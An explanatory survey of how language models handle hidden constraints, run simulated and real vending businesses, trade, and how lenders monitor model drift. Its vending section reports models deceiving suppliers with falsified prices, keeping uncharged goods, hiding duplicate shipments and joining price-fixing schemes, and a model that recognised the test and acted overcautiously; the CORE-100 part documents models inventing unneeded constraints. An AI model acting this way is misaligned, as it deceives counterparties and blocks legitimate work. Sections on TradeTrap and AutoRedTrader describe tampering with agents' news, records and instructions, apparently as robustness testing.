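A score of +4.9 means that Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive", even though the purpose of the trip was to wash the car. The constraint did have an effect, as every model leaned more towards driving for the car wash than for the coffee shop. But it lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount without changing its shape, and the correlation between the two curves was 0.80 to 0.97. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to favour driving at every distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to its weak preference for walking, which even a small shift could reverse.

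A falling curve isn't a mistake in itself. A careful adviser might allow a small chance that the car is already at the car wash, and so be slightly less sure about driving when the distance is short. The six failing models went wrong because the push toward driving was too small to outweigh their preference for walking. In another experiment, a cheaper shop couldn't provide the service the user needed. Five of six models chose the right shop at every price difference, although price still affected their scores.

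These measurements capture a snap judgement, because the models couldn't write out any reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking even to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, though a user would probably get different advice. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving for all six wordings of the car-wash question in the distance experiment, but said "drive" in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, which let models give reasons. Its answer evidently depends on how the tester asks for it.

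### CORE-100

To find out how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues first gave 14 models 500 everyday prompts they had written. When a hidden constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, but only 61.5% of the time on constraints like the one in the car-wash question, where an object must be at the destination. However, the versions of a prompt with and without a constraint differed by about ten words on average, so a change in the answer could have come from the wording.

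They then built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that are much more closely matched and differ in length by at most two words. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough for a person to carry. Five people judged each version, and a scenario could qualify only if at least four of them agreed on the right action in each. Of 141 candidates, 41 were excluded, apparently including a car-wash scenario that failed validation even after a rewrite. That failure lends some support to the complaint that the original question is ambiguous, although the recorded reason doesn't identify which version the raters disagreed about.

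Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled options.

| Model | Cautious answer, constraint present | Cautious answer, constraint absent | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
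| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Every model applied constraints that weren't there more often than it missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would rank first on the usual test, but it also gave the cautious answer 18% of the time when there was no reason for caution, which puts it fourth. GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time when a constraint applied, but invented one nearly a third of the time when none did.

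Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and by less than the margin of error. The human score is also somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios, discarding those on which people disagreed. Like the models, the raters added a constraint more often (10% of cases) than they missed one (about 4%), so part of the imbalance may come from the scenarios. People rated the versions without a constraint as less natural, perhaps because it is odd to be asked about an errand that has none.

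The ten models together wrongly applied the constraint more often than they missed it in every type of scenario except the car-wash type, where an object had to be at the destination. On the 16 scenarios of that type, they missed the constraint 27% of the time and wrongly applied it 19% of the time. On the other types, they missed it at most 8% of the time and wrongly applied it 21% to 28% of the time. When a user asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model answered "drive" only 46% of the time.

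Automatic grading can report errors that the tested model did not make. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to questions with a constraint active and to versions with it removed. When they told the grader about the constraint in the active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without the constraint as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the right answer and the model's response, its grades matched the true results on all 480 answers.

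### SaliTrap

CORE-100 gives a model two options, one of which is always right. People more often ask for help with a plan, and a model may have to point out that the plan can't work. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 impossible requests full of distracting numbers. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of fine sand over 120 metres in an open funnel, carrying at most 8 kilograms per trip at 8 yuan a trip, and the user asks for the number of trips and the total cost. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens.

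The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight models fell below 30%. All 12 failed on 207 of the items. The models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers.

Wu and colleagues kept items that had caused failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. A program rewrote each request until it read naturally and a strong model failed on it. The four models used as targets, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were also among the 12 tested, so their scores are probably lower than they would be on traps designed to catch other models. The grading is also strict, because a model fails even if it points out the problem before doing the calculation.

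The format of the question also matters a great deal. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but came tenth of 12 on SaliTrap, where it avoided 14.4% of the traps. A forced choice between walking and driving prompts a model to consider which would work, while a request for the number of trips implies that the trips are possible.

In many of the failures, the model had noticed the problem. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 27.1% of its answers, and in another 44.0% it identified the problem but went along with the request anyway, so it had noticed the impossibility in at least 71% of cases. Wu and colleagues took answers of this kind from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact alone, such as whether an open funnel can hold sand. The models answered more than 90% of these questions correctly.

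That is good evidence that a model can have a piece of knowledge and not act on it, as Brachman and Levesque had implied by insisting that the two are separate abilities. It is weaker evidence about the cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, because Wu and colleagues put the bare question only to models that had already spotted the impossibility, and those models could be expected to get it right. Their experiments with prompts are more informative about the other cases. When they told GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task was physically possible, the share of answers that they classed as outright failures fell from 27.1% to 0.4%, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge that seemed to be missing. Even with that instruction, it avoided the trap only 57.4% of the time.

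### Better prompts and invented constraints

If a model already has the knowledge, a better prompt might be enough to make it use that knowledge. Jo tested this on the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking 20 times under each condition. Without special instructions, the model never answered "drive". Facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, raised its score to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order raised it to 85% without adding any facts. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

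The remedy often failed inside a longer prompt. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same short prompt worked in all 100 attempts on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jo then added the four steps to a prompt of more than 60 lines from a real product for coaching job candidates. With that prompt, the model said "drive" in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. In one informal trial, the model began with "walk", worked through the four steps, and ended by telling the user to drive.

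Jo and Wu's team used only questions where a constraint applied. Li and colleagues tested prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios, and their results were much less encouraging.

| Study and model | Instruction | Change when the constraint applies | Change in wrongly cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Set out situation, task, action and result | +85 points | Not tested |
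| Wu and colleagues, GLM-5.1 | Check that the task is possible | +31 points | Not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Check that the task is possible | +29 points | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 | Break the goal into steps | +3.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | List the necessary conditions | +0.4 points | +4.9 points |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 | Imagine that a key resource is missing | −0.3 points | +30.8 points |

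The researchers had planned 12 comparisons, covering three prompts and four models. Selectivity improved by more than chance would explain in only one, where DeepSeek R1 was asked to break the goal into steps. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative. A prompt outside the planned 12 asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that a key resource was missing. The model then answered as if the constraint always applied, which cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 but would have barely changed its result on the usual test.

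Two explanations could reconcile these findings. The four models in the CORE-100 prompt tests were already right 87% to 100% of the time when a constraint applied, so a prompt could improve their scores only slightly, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had started at 0%. Some of the gains in the other studies may also come from prompts that make models more suspicious of every question. One of Wu and colleagues' prompts warns that the question may contain a hidden premise that can't be realised, and on SaliTrap that warning is always true. To find out how much of the gain is real, they could replace the open funnel with a bucket and count how often the model still objects.

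A combined score can rise even when an added instruction makes results worse on some questions. On the earlier set of 500 prompts, asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised the share of questions it got right in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. But the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions where a hidden constraint applied, which the instruction was supposed to help with.

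### A 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job

A lender could write its own paired test. In one version, a loan applicant gives her age as 19 and says she has been in the same job for 20 years. Each number is ordinary on its own, but they can't both be true of one person. In the other version, she is 49 and the application is unremarkable. The AI can either query the application, which is the cautious action, or process it as usual.

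An ordinary credit-scoring model produces only a risk score, so it can't flag the impossible claim. A long time in one job usually goes with lower risk, so the claim may well help her. If the lender imposes a monotonicity constraint, requiring that more years in a job never raise the risk score, the model has to rate her at least as safe as an otherwise identical 19-year-old who started last year.

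A separate rule that age minus years in the job must be at least 16 solves this problem. The 19-year-old fails with −1, and the 49-year-old passes with 29. The rule is quick to write once somebody has thought of it, like the FraudBench rule that an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts. A language model that reads applications might catch contradictions that nobody has thought of, and the lender would want to know how reliably it does so.

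A single pair isn't enough to test whether a model compares age with time in the job. A model that queried every 19-year-old and no 49-year-old would have a selectivity of 1 without making that comparison. Querying applicants by age alone would be a poor check and probably unfair to young applicants. The lender also has to vary the time in the job.

| | 1 year in the job | 20 years in the job |
|---|---|---|
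| Aged 19 | Process | Query |
| Aged 49 | Process | Process |

A model that distrusts young people fails in the top left, and one that distrusts long careers fails in the bottom right.

Even a good score on all four may not be good enough. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, but impossible applications are rare in a lender's files. Suppose a model queries 95% of the impossible applications and 30% of the possible ones. It would score 95% on the usual test and 82.5% on balanced accuracy. If 20 of 10,000 applications were impossible, the lender's staff would have to handle 2,994 needless queries to find 19 real errors.

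## Language-model agents that trade or run a business

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly towards a goal. It sends an email or places an order, reads the result and chooses its next action. Its information about earlier steps comes from its context window, which is the text the model can take in at once, and from any notes it has saved. This accumulated context includes the agent's own mistakes, which can affect its later actions. If an agent running a vending machine notes that there are 48 cans in the machine when there are 24, it will order the next batch too late. By contrast, when a model screens loan applications, a mistake on one application has no effect on the next.

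### How errors compound

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step and never corrects its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps without one is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Nearly two runs in three would go wrong, even though a tester who graded single steps would report 99% accuracy.

Now suppose that an agent that has gone wrong has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the damage. Let $q$ be the probability that it is on track. In the long run, new mistakes and repairs balance:

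$$0.01\,q = 0.2\,(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{0.2}{0.21} = 0.95.$$

The agent makes mistakes at the same rate as before, but each one now lasts only five steps on average. It has a 95% chance of being on track at step 100, and the same chance at step 3,000. The agent that never corrects its mistakes has about one chance in 12 trillion of reaching step 3,000 without making one. Halving its error rate would raise its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake only to 61%, so on a long job the ability to recover can matter more than a lower error rate.

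To correct a mistake, an agent needs information that doesn't depend on the mistake. If it has noted down the wrong number of cans, it can find the error by counting them, but rereading the note would only repeat the error. Some mistakes, such as paying a swindler, can't be undone.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending machine business to measure how reliably models perform over long periods. In the first version, described in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ran the business competently, ordering new products and restocking the machine. But in its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, emailed imaginary executives about a critical failure and announced that it was closing the business. When the machine's fees continued,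 it sent an emergency message about unauthorised charges.

Runs that went off course rarely recovered, so the chance of repair in the calculation above was close to zero. The failures had no clear link to when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory probably didn't cause them.

The current version is harder. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its location and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email and moves stock from a storeroom to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, honest ones can go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

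Sherwood News reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led an early ranking with $5,478. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had reached $16,484 by mid-November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the standings. Most of the other figures below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and each is an average over several runs.

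| Model family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Pro, $5,478 | Gemini 4 Carbon, $16,484 |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol, $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol, $14,428 |
| Grok | Grok 4.3, $35 | Grok 4.7, $10,537 |
| Claude Opus | Claude Opus 5, $11,182 | Claude Opus 5.5, $9,235 |
| Claude Fable | Claude Fable 5.1, $5,422 | Claude Fable 5.2, $9,628 |

GPT-6 Astra came second, averaging $15,515. Its margin of error of $1,074 either way is larger than the gap between it and first-place Gemini 4 Carbon, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

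The breakdowns of 2025 have become much rarer among the best models. Andon Labs reports that these models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. They also buy at good prices, by haggling persistently or looking for better suppliers. But memory is still unreliable. Andon Labs wrote in September 2026 that models misremember prices "all the time".

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. The best model makes about a quarter of that. The estimate is a calculation that no person has had to match in the simulation, so it may overstate how well people would do.

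*AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules. An agent can apparently stay coherent for months and still be worse than such a program at deciding how much stock to send to each machine.

### Too much suspicion, and too little honesty

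Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in the November standings, partly because it recognised the test. It recalled a paper describing how the simulator sets demand for each product. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it treated customer complaints as test questions. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, negotiated weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods, 新智元 reports. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the result, because the model's memory was also poor.

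Some of the suspicion was correct, because the simulator does contain dishonest suppliers. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1 apparently had the opposite problem and trusted suppliers too much. Similarly, on CORE-100, models that rarely missed a real constraint often invented one. Fable 5.2's result is hard to apply to a real shop, where the model would have less reason to suspect a test and might order more boldly, or less carefully.

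Under the simulation's instructions, only the agent's final bank balance counts. A shop owner would expect a manager not to invent quotes from competitors, but the instructions don't state this rule, and several models ignored it. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old one had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, so the dishonesty carried over into later steps.

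Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up, because otherwise a lie couldn't be distinguished from bad memory. Dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra made more money than all three and, by Andon Labs' account, never lied. Newer models aren't worse in every respect, either. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games against other agents, while Opus 5.5 considered such schemes about thirty times and took part in none.

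### Shops with real customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first-phase agent, which could research suppliers, handle requests and set prices, lost money as its mistakes and the discounts customers extracted from it added up. Results improved in the second phase, which had a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional agents in new roles. These changes were made together, so nobody knows how much each one helped.

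Andon Labs had installed seven such machines by August 2025. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, and could pay Andon Labs to do the physical work. Futurism reported that a machine in a newspaper's office started with $1,000 and, even with a second agent as its chief executive, ran out of money after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

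Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that by June 2026 the machine at Anthropic was doing so well that it had become boring. "I don't actually think humans can do much better," he said. Petersson sells this kind of system, and his remark seems to conflict with his company's estimate that a good human strategy would earn several times what the best model does in the simulation. Both could be true, because an office shop has a limited number of customers, who ask for what they want, so a better manager may have little left to gain.

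Starting a business is harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own companies and try to sell to real customers. The 15 companies it lists had made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total. Santa Picked Up, a site selling messages about Santa's visit or a similar seasonal product, had made four of those sales and lost $177. Most new companies lose money at first, so we can't yet tell from these figures whether a human founder would have done better.

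### Luck and skill in trading

Traders get much noisier feedback than the manager of a vending machine, who can see that a badly chosen product doesn't sell. If ten traders with no skill each gain or lose 3% a day at random, their results over 60 days have a standard deviation of $3\% \times \sqrt{60} = 23\%$. The best of the ten will typically finish about one and a half standard deviations above the average, which is a gain of around 36%. A two-month contest would therefore produce a winner with an impressive return even if none of the traders had any skill.

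Real skill takes far longer to detect. Suppose an agent has an average advantage of 0.1% a day, which would be extraordinary. For its total advantage to reach twice the standard deviation of the noise, it must trade for $n$ days, where

$$0.1\,n = 2 \times 3\,\sqrt{n}, \qquad n = 3{,}600.$$

That is nearly ten years of daily Bitcoin trading, or 14 years on a stock exchange. Researchers have often tested trading agents over much shorter periods. One published comparison for the agent FinCon runs from October 2022 to June 2023.

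*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) introduced FINSABER, a system that tests investment strategies on past prices, covering two decades and more than 100 stocks. In these tests, the advantages that earlier studies had reported for language models shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose, and earned less than an investor who simply held the shares. When markets fell, they took too much risk and lost heavily. In one set of four tests, an agent called FinMem gained 34.6% in one and lost 18.0%, 22.0% and 48.4% in the others.

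These errors differ from those of a mortgage model trained on data from a boom, because a language model's training data includes accounts of crashes. The language model may have learned that caution helps in a falling market but still fail to recognise one early enough. FINSABER's strategies used models from 2025 or earlier, so its results can't establish how today's models would perform.

Repeating the test with a newer model wouldn't be straightforward either. A model released in late 2026 has learned from text that describes which companies prospered and when markets crashed, so a replay of 2008 or 2020 partly tests its memory. Hiding the names and dates helps only if the model can't guess them from the news. Testing it on prices from after its training ended avoids the problem but leaves only months of data, so the results again depend mostly on luck.

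### CAIA and unreliable sources

*When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAIA, a test based on cryptocurrency markets, where scams and false rumours are common and mistaken payments can't be reversed. It has 178 questions that an analyst might face, such as where a sum of money went or how a token's supply will grow. Each question is tied to a date or a position in the public transaction record (the blockchain), so the answer doesn't change.

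Seventeen models answered every question five times, first from memory and then with 23 tools, including web search and databases of transactions. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of questions on which the majority answer was right. The last column gives the percentage answered correctly at least once in five attempts.

| | Without tools | With tools | At least one of five, with tools |
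|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 67.4% | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6% | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 13.5% | 57.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.5% | 37.1% | 62.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.4% | 24.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20.8% | 17.4% | 54.5% |

All 17 models scored between 12% and 28% without tools. Low scores are mostly to be expected here, because 43% of the questions involve tracing transactions and a model can't give the details of a particular transaction it has never been shown, but Dai and colleagues call the result a catastrophic failure. The scores with tools are more informative. DeepSeek R1 scored slightly lower with tools, perhaps because each tool call is another chance for error.

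The last column can make an agent look safer than it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the right answer at least once in five attempts on 62.4% of the questions, but a single attempt succeeded only 39.3% of the time, and an agent that has sent money to the wrong place can't undo it by trying again. Taking a majority vote among the five attempts doesn't reliably help. GPT-5 was right 70.2% of the time on its first attempt and 67.4% by majority vote, so it evidently tended to repeat its mistakes. Asking an agent to check its work by redoing it may fail for the same reason.

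Sixteen human beginners from university blockchain clubs and startups scored 80% with the same tools, but they answered only about 18 questions, a tenth of the full set. A model that gets 67% of the full set right could easily score ten points higher or lower on 18 questions, so the gap between GPT-5 and the beginners is less certain than it looks. All 17 models are from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have come out since.

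Dai and colleagues also counted the models' 23,463 tool calls. Google and Twitter searches made up 55.5% of them, and specialised blockchain tools 35.6%. The researchers conclude that the models prefer unreliable sources to authoritative ones. The count alone doesn't establish that, since a sensible analyst might search the web first to find out which database to consult. The models' handling of one question is better evidence. They had to find how many crypto tokens people had launched in a given month on Pump.fun, a site for creating them. A single database request would have given the answer, but none of the 17 models made it. They found outdated blog posts, then speculation on social media, and put together wrong answers from those.

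This failure could be a lack of skill, if the models didn't know which tool held the answer, or a lack of robustness, if they would have succeeded without the false posts. CAIA can't distinguish the two, because every model searched the same web with the false posts in it. To separate them, a tester has to run the same agent on the same days twice, once with genuine information and once with tampered information.

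### Altered news and altered records

TradeTrap (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with agents that trade American shares. It tampers with one part of an agent's system at a time, such as its market information, its strategy, its record of what it owns or how it sends orders. Small changes to one part could spread through later decisions until the agent had put far too much money into a few shares and lost heavily. A false record of holdings is especially troublesome because even an agent that reasons perfectly from it will place the wrong order. In the vending example, the equivalent attack is to change the note about the cans.

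*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a trading agent by altering the news it reads. The program makes small changes to genuine stories, such as to a figure, a date or a stated cause, and keeps only versions that stay close to the original and that a detector is unlikely to flag. It then makes more use of the changes that have previously altered the agent's decisions. The agent, built on FinMem's design, chose each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin. The test covered 60 days, from 1 March to 29 April 2023, with new false stories every day.

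The table compares this method with three general-purpose methods that Liu and colleagues adapted to financial news. A decision counts as changed if it differs from the one the agent made for the same day when given only genuine news.

| What the agent could read | Decisions changed, out of 60 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine news only | – | +23.5% |
| Plus stories altered by LIFE | 9 | +39.9% |
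| Plus stories altered by Pliny | 10 | +52.7% |
| Plus stories altered by AutoRedTeamer | 13 | +44.2% |
| Plus stories altered by AutoRedTrader | 16 | +22.3% |
| The same, with a summary of past prices | 11 | +32.3% |

AutoRedTrader changed the most decisions, but the agent's return barely fell, and it rose under the other three attacks. Return is a poor measure of the agent's skill or robustness here, because Bitcoin's price rose by roughly a quarter over those two months, about as much as the agent made with genuine news, and a few lucky purchases can outweigh everything else in such a short period. The number of changed decisions is a better measure of robustness, although a changed decision isn't necessarily a worse one.

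The 16 changes cannot be counted as 16 separate successes for the attacker, because the agent stores the news it reads and carries its holdings forward, so one false story in the first week could change several later choices. Language models also vary from run to run, and some decisions would probably have changed if the agent had gone through the genuine news twice. A third run, using the genuine news again, would show how many.

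The full attack also assumes more access than a publisher of false stories would have. Besides altering the news, it adds text to the agent's standing instructions, for example to make it overconfident or afraid of losses. Without the added text, the attack still changed 14 of the 60 decisions, so an attacker who controlled only the news could have done most of the damage. That attacker would need to control much of the news the agent reads, though, since 69% of the stories it retrieved in the main test were false.

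Liu and colleagues gave the agent past prices to check the news against. They summarised the last 30 days of trading and what had followed similar earlier periods, using only information available at the time. The share of false stories among those retrieved fell from 69% to 42%, and the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11 out of 60. The fall in changed decisions could be chance, but the idea is sound for the same reason that counting the cans is. An attacker who plants a false story about a crash can't easily change the past month's prices. If he can also alter the agent's price data or its notes, as in TradeTrap's tests, the check fails too. Both studies came out before GPT-6 and Gemini 4. Those models have a better memory for a year of vending, but that doesn't show that they would notice a forged record.

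## How lenders catch and contain these failures

Suppose Ben, whose card debt has risen from $600 to $4,000 in five months, applies for a loan. The lender's snapshot model estimates his risk of default at 8%, the average for people who look like him today, but his real risk is 12%. A model that used his history might do better. Lenders also monitor who is applying, pass doubtful cases to staff and test models before using them, and one of these safeguards might catch the mistake.

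### Drift monitoring

If the model is wrong about people like Ben, the lender will find out slowly. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over the next 12 months. The lender has to wait those 12 months to see whether about five of them default. Even then it learns little, because chance alone could easily produce two defaults or eight.

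In the meantime, banks compare current applicants with the people in the training data. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bands, either by score or by an input such as income. If $e$ is a band's share of the training data and $a$ is its share of current applicants, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{\text{bands}} (a-e)\,\ln\frac{a}{e}.$$

No term can be negative, because $a-e$ and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose two score bands each held half of the training data, and the lower one now holds 70% of applicants. The index is then $0.2\ln 1.4 + (-0.2)\ln 0.6 = 0.067 + 0.102$, or about 0.17.

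By one common convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. A value of 0.17 therefore counts as a small change, even though a fifth of the applicants have in effect moved from one band to the other. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical alarm level in financial services.

These thresholds ignore sample size. With ten equal bands and only 100 applicants a month, chance alone produces a PSI that averages about 0.09 and exceeds 0.1 in roughly a third of months. With 10,000 applicants, the average is about 0.001. Small bands can also distort the index. A band that grows from 0.5% to 8% of applicants adds 0.21 by itself, and one that was empty in the training data makes the index infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes replacing the fixed thresholds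 with a statistical test. But in large samples, tests can flag changes too small for any lender to care about. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a standard test rejects stability when the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%.

An alarm also doesn't show whether anything is wrong. When *CredWise* compared later Lending Club loans with those from 2007–2016, the index for the share of credit limits in use was 0.10 in 2017 and 0.33 in 2018. The index for interest rates reached 0.15 in 2018, and it stayed below 0.1 for the other ten inputs the paper lists. Those figures show that borrowers' use of credit had changed, but not that the model's predictions had got worse. An alarm can also go off when borrowers haven't changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard in which more than two recent credit enquiries count as a bad sign. If a new lender checks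 everyone's file for a marketing campaign, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, even though no one's ability to pay has changed.

### What the index misses

The more serious weakness is that the index uses no information about who defaults. In the earlier example of a downturn, the share of Ben's lookalikes with rising balances went from 50% to 80%, and more of the group defaulted. If their current balances look the same as before, the model's inputs and scores don't change and the index stays at zero. If the lender also recorded whether each balance was rising or falling, the index for that fact would be 0.42, well above the usual thresholds. So it can be worth monitoring facts the model doesn't use.

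Monitoring that doesn't use loan outcomes fails when the risk attached to a given borrower profile changes but the borrower data doesn't. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this with 1.37 million Lending Club loans. He trained a model on loans from 2008 and tracked the next ten years with four monitors, two based on the stability index and two on the model's confidence. He then reversed the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans, turning good payers into defaulters and defaulters into good payers. None of the monitors' readings changed, and none could have, because the monitors don't use outcomes. He presents the result as a check on his set-up, not as a discovery.

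His experiment also shows that an alarm can become useless if it never switches off. The index for the inputs was above 0.5 every year from 2009, and all four monitors were over their limits from 2012. When he added noise to borrowers' incomes and debts, the combined alarm level changed in only one of the ten years, because it was already at its maximum in most of the others. A real lender would update its model more than once a decade, but it would still have to decide when to reset the comparison.

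Some software estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own probabilities before the outcomes are known. For example, if 1,000 approved borrowers each have a predicted default risk of 2%, the software uses 20 as the expected number of defaults. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that this is circular, because the estimate is valid only if the model is still calibrated, which is what the lender wanted to check.

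Lenders can detect these failures by comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes, but the outcomes arrive late. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), which uses mental-health data, a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor of its inputs reliably signaled the drop. A detector that used real outcomes never went off when they arrived a month late, but the simulation covered only about 34 days, so the detector had just a few days of outcomes to use.

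Once defaults occur, the lender should check more than one measure, because Shoeibi and colleagues warn that either AUC or the Brier score can mislead on its own.

### When to pass a case to a person

Monitoring applies to the whole pool of applicants. The safeguard for Ben's own application is abstention, in which the lender passes a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. The lender has to judge when that is worth the cost.

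Suppose the lender loses $5,000 on a default, loses $500 in profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and pays $200 for a review. Assume for now that the reviewer always makes the right decision. If $p$ is the risk of default, the expected costs are as follows.

| Action | Expected cost | Cost at Ben's predicted risk of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Approve automatically | $5,000p$ | $400 |
| Decline automatically | $500(1-p)$ | $460 |
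| Review | 200 | $200 |

Approving costs less than a review when $5{,}000p < 200$, which means a risk below 4%. Declining costs less than a review when $500(1-p) < 200$, which means a risk above 60%. Ben and everyone else in between go to review. The range is lopsided because a default costs ten times as much as a wrongly refused loan. Without reviewers, the lender would approve Ben and everyone else below 9.1%, the risk at which approving and declining cost the same.

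*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Under Chow's rule, both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a review costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the system decides only when one answer is at least 80% likely. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the exact probability matters only near the thresholds. Ben's lender treats a 1% risk and a 3% risk the same way, so it can tolerate errors in that range, but it needs to know whether an applicant's risk is above or below 4%.

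That makes calibration essential. In the earlier example of a recession that multiplied everyone's risk by seven, the model still estimated a 1.5% risk for its riskier borrowers when their true risk was 10.5%. Ben's lender would approve all of them automatically, without sending any to its reviewers, at an expected cost of $525 each.

The assumption of a perfect reviewer matters just as much. Half of the people who look like Ben are really like Ana and have a 4% risk. Suppose the reviewer learns only which applicants are which from the old statements. The lender would then approve the Anas, at an expected cost of $200 each, and decline the Bens, at $440 each. The average is $320, only $80 less than approving everyone, so a $200 review isn't worth paying for. Adding the old balances to the model could save the same amount at almost no cost per application.

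*READY or Not* (2026) points out that a model's abstention rate doesn't measure what happens to the cases it passes to reviewers. It therefore evaluates the model and its reviewers as one system, with a single error rate and cost.

### Unfamiliar applicants

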